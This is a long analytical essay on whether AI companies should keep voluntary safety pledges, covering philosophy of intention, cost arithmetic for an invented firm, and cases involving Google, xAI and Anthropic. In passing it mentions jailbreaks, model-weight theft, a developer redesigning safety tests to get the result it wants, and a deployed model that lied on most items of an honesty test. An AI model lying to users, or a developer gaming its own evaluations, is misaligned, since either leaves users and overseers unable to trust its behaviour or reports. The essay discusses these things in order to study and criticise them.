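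Michael Bratman takes a position between resolute and sophisticated choice. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thinks resolute choice leaves people too little room to change their minds, while sophisticated choice can't explain why they should sometimes stick to a plan against their current preferences. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he instead asks whether you would regret following through once the plan was over. Someone who has decided to stop at one glass of wine will probably be glad tomorrow that they refused the second, so Bratman would stick to that plan. He would not drink the toxin, because someone who drinks it will wish they hadn't.

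Bratman's test is useful to managers who want to drop a safety check the night before a launch because a rival has just released a model. Under the test, they should wait if they would be glad a year later that they had. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman also defends habits of not reopening decisions, since people have limited time to think and need to coordinate. This supports a company rule against renegotiating pledges in launch week. But if the managers would still, years later, regard a six-month delay as a pure loss, the test gives them no reason to accept it.

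### When the promiser is a company

The person who decides whether to keep a company's pledge may not have made it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. A new manager may feel no attachment to a predecessor's plan. But the staff and customers that the pledge attracted are still with the company, so Gauthier's comparison makes sense if the manager applies it to the company's whole history, not just their own time there.

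It also matters whose decision counts as the company's. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, explains that Bratman later based his no-regret condition on an account of what makes an action fully the agent's own. In a company, the rules about who may decide largely determine which decisions are the company's own. If only the board can change a pledge, a product manager's impatience doesn't mean the company has changed its mind.

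Those rules also help outsiders judge how the company is likely to behave. Outsiders can't inspect its intentions, but they can read its policies and check whether it kept earlier pledges when that was difficult. A record of keeping easy pledges is weaker evidence, as is a strict policy that the chief executive can quickly rewrite.

A company can also arrange a penalty for itself, which Kavka's billionaire forbids. Suppose the invented company signs a contract to pay a customer $3,000m if it releases the model without the safeguards. Waiting costs $2,000m, so keeping the pledge is now cheaper, and Gauthier and Parfit would agree that the company should wait. But the customer may want the new model as much as the company does and waive the penalty in return for a discount. In Kavka's version of this idea, you make the promise to someone who would not later let you out of it. The company likewise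 needs a counterparty that does not gain from an early release.

A company could also put the pledge in its charter and make the charter hard to amend. The disadvantage is that it may then be legally bound to keep the pledge even if doing so turns out to be worse than never having made it. Gauthier's farmer can break his promise in that situation.

### Justified and blameless breaches

Karnofsky's case for rewriting the RSP is closer to Parfit's view than to Gauthier's, because he focuses on what the old commitments would achieve from now on. Mowshowitz, one of Karnofsky's critics, reports that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its commitments merely because it had made them, if that meant a senseless pause. He still thinks the company must answer for breaking them, and for making promises it was inevitably going to break.

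Gauthier's limit leads to a similar conclusion. A long pause while rivals continued could plausibly have left Anthropic worse off than if it had never made the pledge. If so, even Gauthier would not have wanted the company to keep it. But on his account, a rational company that foresaw this could not have made the pledge sincerely. The result might be different for a company that cares mostly about safety. It would ask whether pausing would leave the world safer than if it had never made the pledge, and the answer would depend heavily on its rivals.

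Whether a company should keep its promise, whether it should have made it, and whether it owes something to the people who relied on it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport, but that morning your child has to go to hospital, you should break the promise. You did nothing wrong by making it, but you still owe your friend a phone call and perhaps the taxi fare. If you had carelessly promised two friends lifts to different airports at the same time, you would also be justified in breaking one promise, because you couldn't keep both. But you would be to blame for having made both.

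Whether Anthropic's withdrawal was blameless therefore depends on what its leaders knew in 2023. Karnofsky's early doubts about protecting model weights from state attackers are only indirect evidence, since he did not work there at the time. Evidence that the people who approved the first RSP privately expected to abandon the pause pledge as soon as it became burdensome would be more damaging. They would deserve less blame if they had honestly misjudged how rivals and governments would behave.

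The company can owe something in either case. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the pause pledge has a stronger complaint than someone who only admired it. At a minimum, the company owes such people early notice and an honest explanation, and Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it acted against the old policy. Gauthier's theory does not remove these obligations, because he deliberately sets morality aside by writing about "assurances" instead of promises.

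According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky treats the angry reaction to the rewrite as a further reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz replies that the prospect of such anger gave the commitments their force. He is right about the incentive, because if audiences forgave every withdrawal made for a good reason, companies would have much less reason to be careful about what they promised.

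## Estimating what a broken pledge costs in reputation

Anger over a broken pledge costs a company money only if the angry people can hurt it. A customer who stops trusting an AI company but keeps paying for its models costs it no money. The company should therefore estimate how likely each audience is to notice the breach, what that audience could do about it, and how long the damage would last.

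### Who notices, who can punish and for how long

The table gives plausible answers for a frontier AI company. In it, "the safety community" means the researchers, campaigners and watchdog groups who follow AI risk closely.

| Audience | What it can notice | How it can punish | How long that may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Mostly what the press reports | Buy from a rival | Until the company has the best model again |
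| Staff and recruits | Breaches inside the company | Resign, turn down offers, talk to journalists | Years, if experienced people leave |
| Investors | Press reports and company filings | Pay less for shares | Until the next good results |
| Regulators and legislators | Published documents, and whatever the law lets them demand | Investigate, pass stricter laws | Decades, if they pass a law |
| Rivals | Released models and their documents | Drop their own pledges, refuse agreements | Until the next negotiation, or longer |
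| Safety community | Small changes in published policies | Criticise publicly, advise recruits to go elsewhere | Years, because watchdogs keep records |

The last column can change the estimate a great deal. In the earlier example, customers had a 20% chance of noticing a silent breach and staff a 90% chance. The expected loss of $1,350m assumed that anyone who noticed would stay away forever. Suppose instead that customers come back after one year and staff after five. Customers' trust is worth $300m a year and staff's trust $100m. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss is $54m from customers and $332m from staff, or $386m in total. Staff now account for most of the loss, although customers' trust is worth three times as much per year.

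### What outsiders can check

The chance that anyone notices a broken pledge depends heavily on the kind of pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024.

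The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is higher than its scores for individual companies allow.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security to potential thieves. But if outsiders can't tell a company that protects its weights from one that doesn't, neither has much reputational reason to spend money on security. For this pledge, p is close to zero for almost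 everyone except the company's own staff and anyone who steals the weights.

Some of the high scores are also weak evidence of compliance. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that generate either. Every company reported its flagship model's capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and a company would probably do it without a pledge because it helps sell the model.

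Vague wording makes breaches harder to establish even when the evidence is public. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about one in four. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main cause. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If trained scorers find such cases difficult, a busy customer is unlikely to reach a confident verdict. A company should therefore estimate p as the chance that an audience both notices the breach and is convinced it was one.

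Promises to publish a document by a set date are much easier to check. In February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen signatories had not met every part of their commitment.

### What companies lost by missing emissions targets

Corporate climate targets are the closest case that researchers have measured. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose emissions targets were due in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting before the final results were due, without having met their targets. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives Finnair as an example. In 2020, the airline's financial statements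 did not mention its old target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

Some of these firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, but many others were probably hiding a failure. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of the firms from their disclosed emissions, and 63% of those would have missed their target. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain the silence.

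The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. All three were among the 26 failures that firms had admitted in their own sustainability reports, so about one in nine admitted failures received coverage, compared with none of the other 62.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for a penalty for missing targets. They found no statistically significant movement in share prices over the three days around the release of survey data, sustainability reports or news coverage. Compared with firms that met their targets, firms that missed them also saw no significant change in environmental ratings, media sentiment or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when firms first announced their targets, so a firm could benefit from making a promise without any measurable loss from breaking it.

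Two well-known firms fared worse. When headlines reported that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed their targets, their shares returned 5.8% and 4.2% less than expected over about two trading weeks. Both firms also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the headlines caused the falls, since other news could have moved the shares. But they suggest that the average firm escaped punishment partly because nobody noticed it had missed its target. They also support Jiang and colleagues' worry that honest firms may suffer more than firms that hide their failures.

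The invented AI company faces the same temptation to breach its pledge silently. If p were 3.4%, the rate at which the press covered missed climate targets, a silent breach would cost it about $123m in expected trust, compared with $1,440m for open withdrawal.

For most AI pledges, 3.4% is much too low, because only about a dozen companies publish frontier safety frameworks, and journalists and watchdogs look for a safety report whenever one of them releases a major model. The emissions study suggests that scrutiny matters. Firms whose emissions received more press coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to let them disappear, and targets also disappeared less often in countries with a freer press. But firms in countries that required environmental disclosure let more targets disappear, possibly because dropping a target quietly was easier than reporting a failure.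 These are correlations, and Jiang and colleagues relied on firms to report their own progress.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that this appeared to break promises to report on major new models, which Google had made in the White House commitments, in a G7 code of conduct and at the Seoul AI summit. By 2 April, reporters had noticed and a Google spokesperson was telling them that a report was on its way.

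Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card, the usual document for such information, would follow at the production launch. Days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and added details of specific safety tests on 28 April. It called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported.

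The strongest public reaction came in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked the company to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline and name the outside bodies involved in testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. No regulator is known to have punished the company over the delay, and nobody has shown that it lost customers.

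The criticism may have led Google to disclose some details of its testing. In April, Google would not say whether the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, had examined the model. In August, it told TIME that it had given the institute access only after the release, and it named three other outside testers. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, says Google's technical reports up to June had named none of them. Answering these questions caused Google some embarrassment and took staff time, but both were small compared with months of delay.

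Customers who cared about safety reports would have gained little by moving from Google to OpenAI or Meta, which made it harder for them to punish Google. OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days late. It then announced that it would not publish one for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier. Researchers also criticised Meta for the thin documentation of Llama 4. The campaigners focused on Google mainly because its AI laboratory is in London.

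Google's later behaviour also suggests that the penalty was small. In its safety framework, the company promises new evaluations when an update substantially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, raising its score on one reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Google first said its existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further tests, which it had not published. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues, and Google may well have done the tests it described. But if the earlier criticism had done Google much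 harm, it would have had good reason to publish them at launch.

### xAI's missed deadline

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 but missed its own 10 May deadline for finishing it. Wiggers (2025) reported this three days later in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, after the Midas Project had noticed.

More criticism followed in July, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged xAI to bring its draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. That month xAI also released its Grok 4 model without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published a fuller framework in August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the Seoul deadline. The criticism may have sped this up, but the company might have finished the document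 in August anyway.

In its new framework, xAI made an unusually precise pledge not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, one week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. The pledge's precision made the lapse easy to find, since an outsider only had to compare two numbers, but it didn't make the lapse damaging to the company.

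Investors had a chance in 2026 to penalise xAI for breaking its safety pledges. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February at a valuation of $250bn and prepared to sell shares to the public. In May, several safety groups wrote to warn investors that xAI's safety record could affect how they should value the combined company, as WIRED reported. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and raised $75bn, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The sale shows only that xAI's lapses did not stop SpaceX from raising a very large amount of money. Investors were also buying into a rocket and satellite business, and they might have paid more if xAI had kept its pledges.

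Most of xAI's co-founders also left between February and late March 2026, but attributing their departures to the broken pledges would require further evidence. An adviser to union pension funds complained that SpaceX had not told investors about the departures, but Bloomberg reported the complaint without mentioning any connection with safety. The departures also followed the takeover, which is an obvious alternative explanation.

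Few people expected xAI to be especially careful, so the missed deadline probably changed few opinions. A company with a better reputation has more to lose. Reputational pressure worked badly in this case, and the law has since partly replaced it. California now requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and xAI (2025) describes its December 2025 framework as complying with that law.

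### Anthropic's revenue after it dropped the pause pledge

When Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, its best-known safety commitment, in February 2026, it had a much better reputation for safety than xAI. Anthropic's stated run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) more than tripled from $14bn that month to over $47bn in May.

This makes a mass departure of customers very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the withdrawal cost nothing. To measure the cost, we would need to know what Anthropic's revenue would have been in May if it had kept the pledge, and nobody can observe that. Suppose the withdrawal lost it 5% of its sales. Without the withdrawal, its run rate would have been about $49.5bn instead of $47bn. Both figures look like spectacular growth, but the difference is about $2.5bn a year, roughly six times the $400m a year that the invented company's entire reputation is worth.

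Several other things changed in the same months. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.6, and new models drive its revenue. Its public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could have attracted some customers and put off others. Demand for AI was growing across the industry. If Anthropic was short of computing power, as fast-growing AI companies often are, new customers could have replaced any who left, and the loss would not have appeared in its revenue.

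Customers may not have wanted the pledge. A business that depends on Claude might welcome news that its supplier is less likely to pause. The withdrawal could then have raised sales while lowering trust among people who cared about safety, and revenue would reflect only the combined effect.

Comparing Anthropic's growth with its rivals' over the same months would remove the effect of industry-wide demand, but not the effects of a new model or the Pentagon dispute. A better test would use Anthropic's own records to compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before the announcement with those whose contracts came up just after. Because the test would cover only an open withdrawal, it would help estimate s, the share of trust lost by admitting a change of mind, but would be of little use for estimating the penalty for a silent breach.

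Several safety researchers and commentators did report a loss of trust. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make future coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. Others had little trust to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. As Gallagher notes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

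These statements are evidence of disappointment, but they don't measure how much it might cost Anthropic. Part of the cost may appear only when Anthropic next wants people to believe a promise. For example, a new pledge might be worth $3 billion to a company if people believed it. If an earlier withdrawal lowers the chance that they will believe it from 80% to 50%, the pledge's expected value falls by $900 million. Current revenue would not show this loss, and a company that never wanted to make another strong promise would not incur it.

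### Which audiences impose real costs

The safety community has little direct power over a company's income. It affects the company's calculation mostly through p, by making other audiences more likely to notice a breach. The Midas Project spotted xAI's missed deadline before the press reported it, and PauseAI published the parliamentarians' letter to Google. A higher p matters little if journalists, staff and officials do nothing once they notice.

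Legislators can impose large costs, but these are spread across the industry, so a single company has less reason to fear them. Suppose a lapse raises the chance of a strict new law by one percentage point, and the law would cost each of five companies $2,000m. The expected cost to the industry is $100m, but the company responsible bears only $20m of it. (The law might still be good for the public.) Legislation can also be slow. In the Google episode, Britain had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI months before the 60 parliamentarians wrote their letter.

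Staff and recruits are the most likely to do a company serious harm over a broken pledge, by resigning or turning down jobs. Staff know about breaches that nobody else can see, some of them joined because of the company's promises, and the company can't quickly replace its best researchers. But this is a judgement based on their position, since none of the three AI cases provides a count of people who resigned or turned down a job because of the broken pledge. Staff may hardly react at a company where most people came for the pay or the technical challenge.

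There is no good evidence that customers punish these lapses. They may still react strongly to a breach that harms them directly, such as a supplier secretly dropping a security measure that protects their data. Late model cards and a pause that never happened are not breaches of that kind, so they don't show how customers would react to one. Investors seem to ignore most missed climate targets. They may react when the failure makes headlines, but two falls in share prices are too few for an AI company to base an estimate on.

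The evidence is weakest on how rivals react. A rival that sees a company abandon its pledge may relax its own safeguards or refuse to sign a joint agreement, and either response could do more harm than a lost customer. But the rival might have done the same anyway for commercial reasons, and nobody has separated the effect of the broken pledge from the effect of those reasons.

A company can supplement public evidence by asking people who turn down its job offers whether its record on pledges affected their decision. It can ask departing staff and lost customers the same question. It should start before it faces a pledge that is hard to keep, so that it has earlier answers to compare with those it collects after a breach.

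## Deciding whether to promise, and in what words

Once a company can estimate what breaking a promise would cost, it can work out whether to make the promise. Suppose the invented company has not yet promised anything. If it promises to hold back each new model until the safeguards are ready, customers and recruits who like the promise will immediately bring it $1,000m. The promise will restrict the company, and cost it money, only if a model is ready before its safeguards. Let q be the chance of that.

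### The arithmetic of promising

If the pledge binds, the company loses $1,440m by withdrawing it or $2,000m by keeping it. The promise is worth making if its $1,000m benefit exceeds that loss multiplied by q, the probability that the pledge binds. So q must be below 0.69 if the company would withdraw the pledge, or below 0.5 if it would keep it. The $1,000m should include only the benefit that the announcement adds.

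On these figures, a company that plans to withdraw can promise more freely than one that plans to keep its word. But if people half-expect the withdrawal and the gain falls to $500m, the first limit drops to 0.35. A company that people trust to wait still gets the full $1,000m. With q at 0.4, the trusted company gains $200m on average by promising, while the doubted company loses $76m.

Timing also matters, because the company gains from a promise before it faces the cost of withdrawing it. If the pledge won't bind for three years, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces that cost to about $1,050m in today's money. Making the promise then pays at almost any q, as long as people believe it. For a company that expects the race to end soon, with a discount factor of 0.6, withdrawal costs at most $240m, so the promise is profitable even if the pledge is certain to bind. The companies that care least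 about future trust therefore lose the least by promising, and audiences should ask how far ahead a company is planning before they reward its promise.

A promise also costs a company less if it cares about other people. Suppose it values the harm from an early release at $1,000m, as in the earlier example. Waiting costs $2,000m, so without a pledge the company would release early and accept the harm. A pledge would make it wait and lose the $2,000m, but would also prevent the harm. The company would be only $1,000m worse off, so promising pays unless the pledge is certain to bind.

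Some pledges are certain to bind. A promise to publish a safety framework by February requires work whatever happens, so the company only has to weigh that work against the benefit of promising. For a pause pledge, the chance that it will bind, q, is harder to estimate and can rise quickly. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders came to see a reasonable chance that within two years the company would reach capabilities for which the old RSP required protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

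### Goals that a company can reach

The value of q depends partly on whether the company can finish the safeguards in time. Karnofsky concludes from Anthropic's experience that a public goal works best if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A robustly beneficial goal is one that will probably still look like a good use of effort when circumstances change.

Karnofsky cites Anthropic's weapons filters, which had to withstand jailbreaks (tricks that make a model break its rules), as an example of an ambitious goal that proved achievable. The security goals worked less well. Some staff thought the ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees. He believes Anthropic probably met this easier version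 even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

The goals for later safety levels were further out of reach. Karnofsky cites a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the highest level of security for model weights impossible at present and likely to need help from national security agencies. He says the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Anthropic could either bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve its security gradually and hope it would not have to meet the standard soon. He compares this to a five-kilometre run, which he would finish faster by trying to beat his own best time than by trying to beat the world record.

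An unreachable goal can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Anthropic's policy would have required a pause or slowdown if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. METR (2024) describes a similar danger. When a model reaches a test's threshold of concern, the right response is often to pause and build a better test, but the developer can then design the new test to produce the result it wants. A pledge should therefore specify who may replace a test and require the company to publish the old result first.

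Even an achievable goal may not be beneficial in a wide range of circumstances. Karnofsky worries that the effort to protect model weights drew attention away from dull, everyday security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. When Anthropic chose the goals for its 2026 roadmap, it asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was feasible. It also asked in what circumstances it might regret the commitment. Any company can ask both questions before it announces a goal.

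The main objection to this test is that achievable goals may leave the risk too high. A town that can afford only a three-metre flood wall should probably build one, but it won't keep people safe from a five-metre flood. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the 2026 rewrite, criticizes the new policy for setting no red lines and for letting Anthropic decide whether its own safety argument is good enough. That discretion is a problem because a company that badly wants to release a model can convince itself that a weak argument is sufficient.

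METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) took a stricter approach. It warned that some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, would need protections far beyond anything available, and suggested that a company might commit to pausing indefinitely if it reached them. A company can always pause, even when it can't build the safeguards it would need to continue, so whether it should promise to pause depends on whether it would go through with it.

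Karnofsky's solution is to separate what the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low from what a company expects to achieve alone. Anthropic now publishes the first as recommendations and the second as its own goals. This is more honest than promising the impossible, if the company says how far its goals fall short of the recommendations. But the recommendations don't restrain Anthropic, and readers can't tell from them when it would stop.

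### Writing an escape clause

A company that would keep a pledge in most but not all circumstances needs an escape clause. The clause should specify what triggers it, who may invoke it and what the company must disclose.

METR's 2023 sample clause is for a developer that fears reckless rivals will race ahead while it waits. The developer may continue scaling in some scenarios if it believes that the risk from other companies' continued scaling is unacceptably high and it has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Meanwhile, it must work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. It must tell its staff, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. It must also say clearly that AI systems, including its own, pose an immediate risk of catastrophe.

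This wording requires a lot of disclosure but doesn't specify who in the company makes the decision. The company has to tell its board but doesn't need the board's approval, and it doesn't have to make a public announcement. Requiring a company to call its own models dangerous before it can proceed may also backfire, because it gives the company a strong motive to insist that they are safe.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of RSPs with METR, now thinks the wording expected too much of safety tests. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. If the clause requires proof of high risk, it may not apply when the company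 needs it.

A loose trigger causes the opposite problem. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggested that companies might stop following their commitments if an outsider was "close to building more capable models than ours". The primer doesn't define "close". A leading developer usually has a rival close behind, so the clause could release it from the pledge at the frontier, when the pledge is most likely to require a pause. Karnofsky hoped at the time that companies would not need the clause soon, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had shown interest in such commitments.

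The invented company can work out how much of its promise such a clause would leave. Suppose there is a 40% chance that its safeguards will be late, and a rival will be close enough to trigger the clause in 90% of those cases. The pledge will then hold the company back only 4% of the time, and the expected cost of keeping it falls from $800m to $80m. People who read the clause will give the company little credit for the pledge, while those who don't may give it the full $1,000m and feel cheated later.

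A better clause for this company might let the board suspend the pledge for 90 days if an outside evaluator confirms that a rival has released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. The clause would depend on a rival's release rather than its plans because outsiders can check a release more easily. Before releasing anything, the company would have to publish the evaluator's findings and its own estimate of the risk. The board would have to justify the suspension again to extend it beyond 90 days.

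The company could also commit to paying a set amount each time it uses the exception, such as $300m to independent safety researchers. It would then have no reason to use the exception to avoid a delay that would cost it less than $300m. Without such a payment, managers may treat an explicit exception as permission and use it in borderline cases. That risk is a reason to have few exceptions, but leaving one out makes sense only if the company would keep its pledge in the circumstances it would have covered.

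Some measures burden a company heavily and achieve little unless its rivals adopt them too. For these, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, suggests a conditional promise, in which the company commits to the measure if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will do the same, and explains what would count as assurance. The company doesn't need an escape clause for rivals who refuse to join, because the promise only takes effect once they have agreed. A conditional promise protects the public less than an unconditional one that the company would keep, but more than one it would drop as soon as a rival got close.

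Any exception also has to appear wherever the company describes its pledge. When Anthropic described the pause pledge to the British government, it wrote that it would pause or delay "whenever" it could not keep up with its safety procedures. An official who read that sentence would not have expected the RSP's exception for extreme emergencies.

### The disputed promise not to push the frontier

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said the most capable version, Opus, outperformed rival models on most of the common tests. This surprised some people who follow AI safety, because they believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities.

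The belief came largely from private conversations. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about a later model, Stein-Perlman writes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern described a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left a similar impression. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build leading models for its own research but release only second-best ones, to avoid speeding up the race.

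Anthropic's early behaviour fitted this account. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. Some prospective employees reportedly heard about the supposed promise too. It is unclear whether Moskovitz would have kept his money, or whether any of the recruits would have gone elsewhere, if they had expected Anthropic to release the most capable model available.

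Some Anthropic employees gave a different account, saying that holding back had been a priority for a time but never an explicit policy. One who joined later recalled a looser strategy: to think carefully about releases and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He attributed the confusion to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Stein-Perlman accepts that there was no "hard public commitment" and that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound. But he criticizes the company for not clarifying what it had committed to, even after the confusion over Claude 3.

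The evidence for a firm promise is weak because it is mainly people's memories of private conversations. But Moskovitz and Gwern came away with much the same idea, and if they were mistaken, the mistake helped Anthropic's standing with people who feared an AI race. Most likely, Amodei described a strategy that his listeners took as a commitment, but the public evidence doesn't rule out a firmer assurance that the company later dropped.

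Anthropic lost some people's trust under either explanation, and it never got to choose the wording. A promise that nobody writes down has no trigger, end date or escape clause. Executives can avoid making such promises by saying whether they are describing a plan or making a commitment, and by listing all the company's commitments on one public page. If a false belief spreads anyway, the company should correct it, even if the belief is flattering, because an investor who learns the truth only after investing may feel deceived rather than just disappointed.

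A company can also promise very little and still be clear. For example, it can say that it will follow a policy until it announces a change, and that it will give staff and customers 60 days' notice. People can then plan around the policy without mistaking it for a permanent promise.

### Penalising only the companies that promise

Critics can accuse a company of breaking its promise only if it made one. Suppose one company promises ten safety measures and carries out seven, while another promises nothing and carries out three. If critics count only broken promises, the first company has three failures and the second has none, although the first does more for safety. Similarly, the study of the White House commitments scored only companies that had signed them, so Apple got an embarrassingly low score and companies that never signed got none.

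This can discourage ambitious promises. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first RSP if he had expected people to treat any loosening of it as dishonourable. He is only one person, but he has helped design such policies for Anthropic and other developers, so his view may affect what several companies are willing to promise.

Harsher punishment doesn't always have this effect, because it can make promises more believable. Suppose public anger raises the invented company's cost of withdrawal from $1,440m to $2,400m. The company will then keep its pledge, since waiting costs only $2,000m. If people who had half-expected a withdrawal realise this, the gain from promising rises from $500m to $1,000m, and the limit on q rises from 0.35 to 0.5. But if they give the company no more credit than before, the limit falls to 0.25, and the company will make fewer promises.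 Critics who want companies to make strong pledges therefore have to reward credible ones as well as punish breaches.

When another forum user suggested that a watchdog should keep a "wall of shame" for companies that backtrack, Stein-Perlman replied that this would discourage companies from making specific commitments that outsiders could check. He thought that a company that makes real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any, and that a watchdog could still publicise breaches well if it did so with some nuance.

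The other user then proposed a table with a column for each company and a row for each measure companies ought to take. A cell would be black if the company had not promised the measure, orange if it had only promised it, and green if it was doing it. Stein-Perlman called this progress, but he thought nearly all commitments were too weak or vague to deserve so much attention. He worries less about clear violations than about companies that fully comply with weak policies and are still unsafe. He would rather judge how well a company is preparing for dangerous models than how closely it follows its own rules.

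The colours also have a flaw, because a company could turn its black cells orange by making promises it doesn't intend to keep. A watchdog could fix this by scoring what each company does, whether or not it promised to, and listing broken promises separately. The company that kept seven of its ten promises would score seven, with three breaches listed beside it, and the silent company would score three, with no breaches. A recruit who wants to work where safety practices are strongest should probably choose the first company. A rival deciding whether to rely on that company's word in a joint agreement might care more about the three breaches.

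## Keeping a pledge when it is expensive

On its original figures, the invented company should withdraw its pledge, because withdrawing costs $1,440m and waiting for the safeguards costs $2,000m. Modest changes to those figures make waiting the cheapest choice. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted costs to keep safety limits they could have relaxed.

### When waiting costs less than withdrawing

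Suppose the delay lasts four months, so each month costs $500m. If the company could finish the safeguards in six weeks, waiting would cost $750m, about half the cost of withdrawing. A silent breach would then be better than waiting only if outsiders had less than a 21% chance of noticing it. So if the delay is short and outsiders would easily notice a breach, the company should keep its pledge.

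Withdrawing a pledge costs a company more when the pledge is central to how it presents itself, because people may conclude that its other promises are unreliable too. If withdrawal lost the invented company 70% of the trust at stake instead of 40%, it would cost $2,520m, and the company should wait the full four months. A larger audience also raises the cost. If the trust at stake were worth $5,500m instead of $3,600m, withdrawing would cost $2,200m even if only 40% of it were lost.

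Recruits may be a valuable part of that audience. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates do. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise the practice because Anthropic hires for cultural fit. Rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

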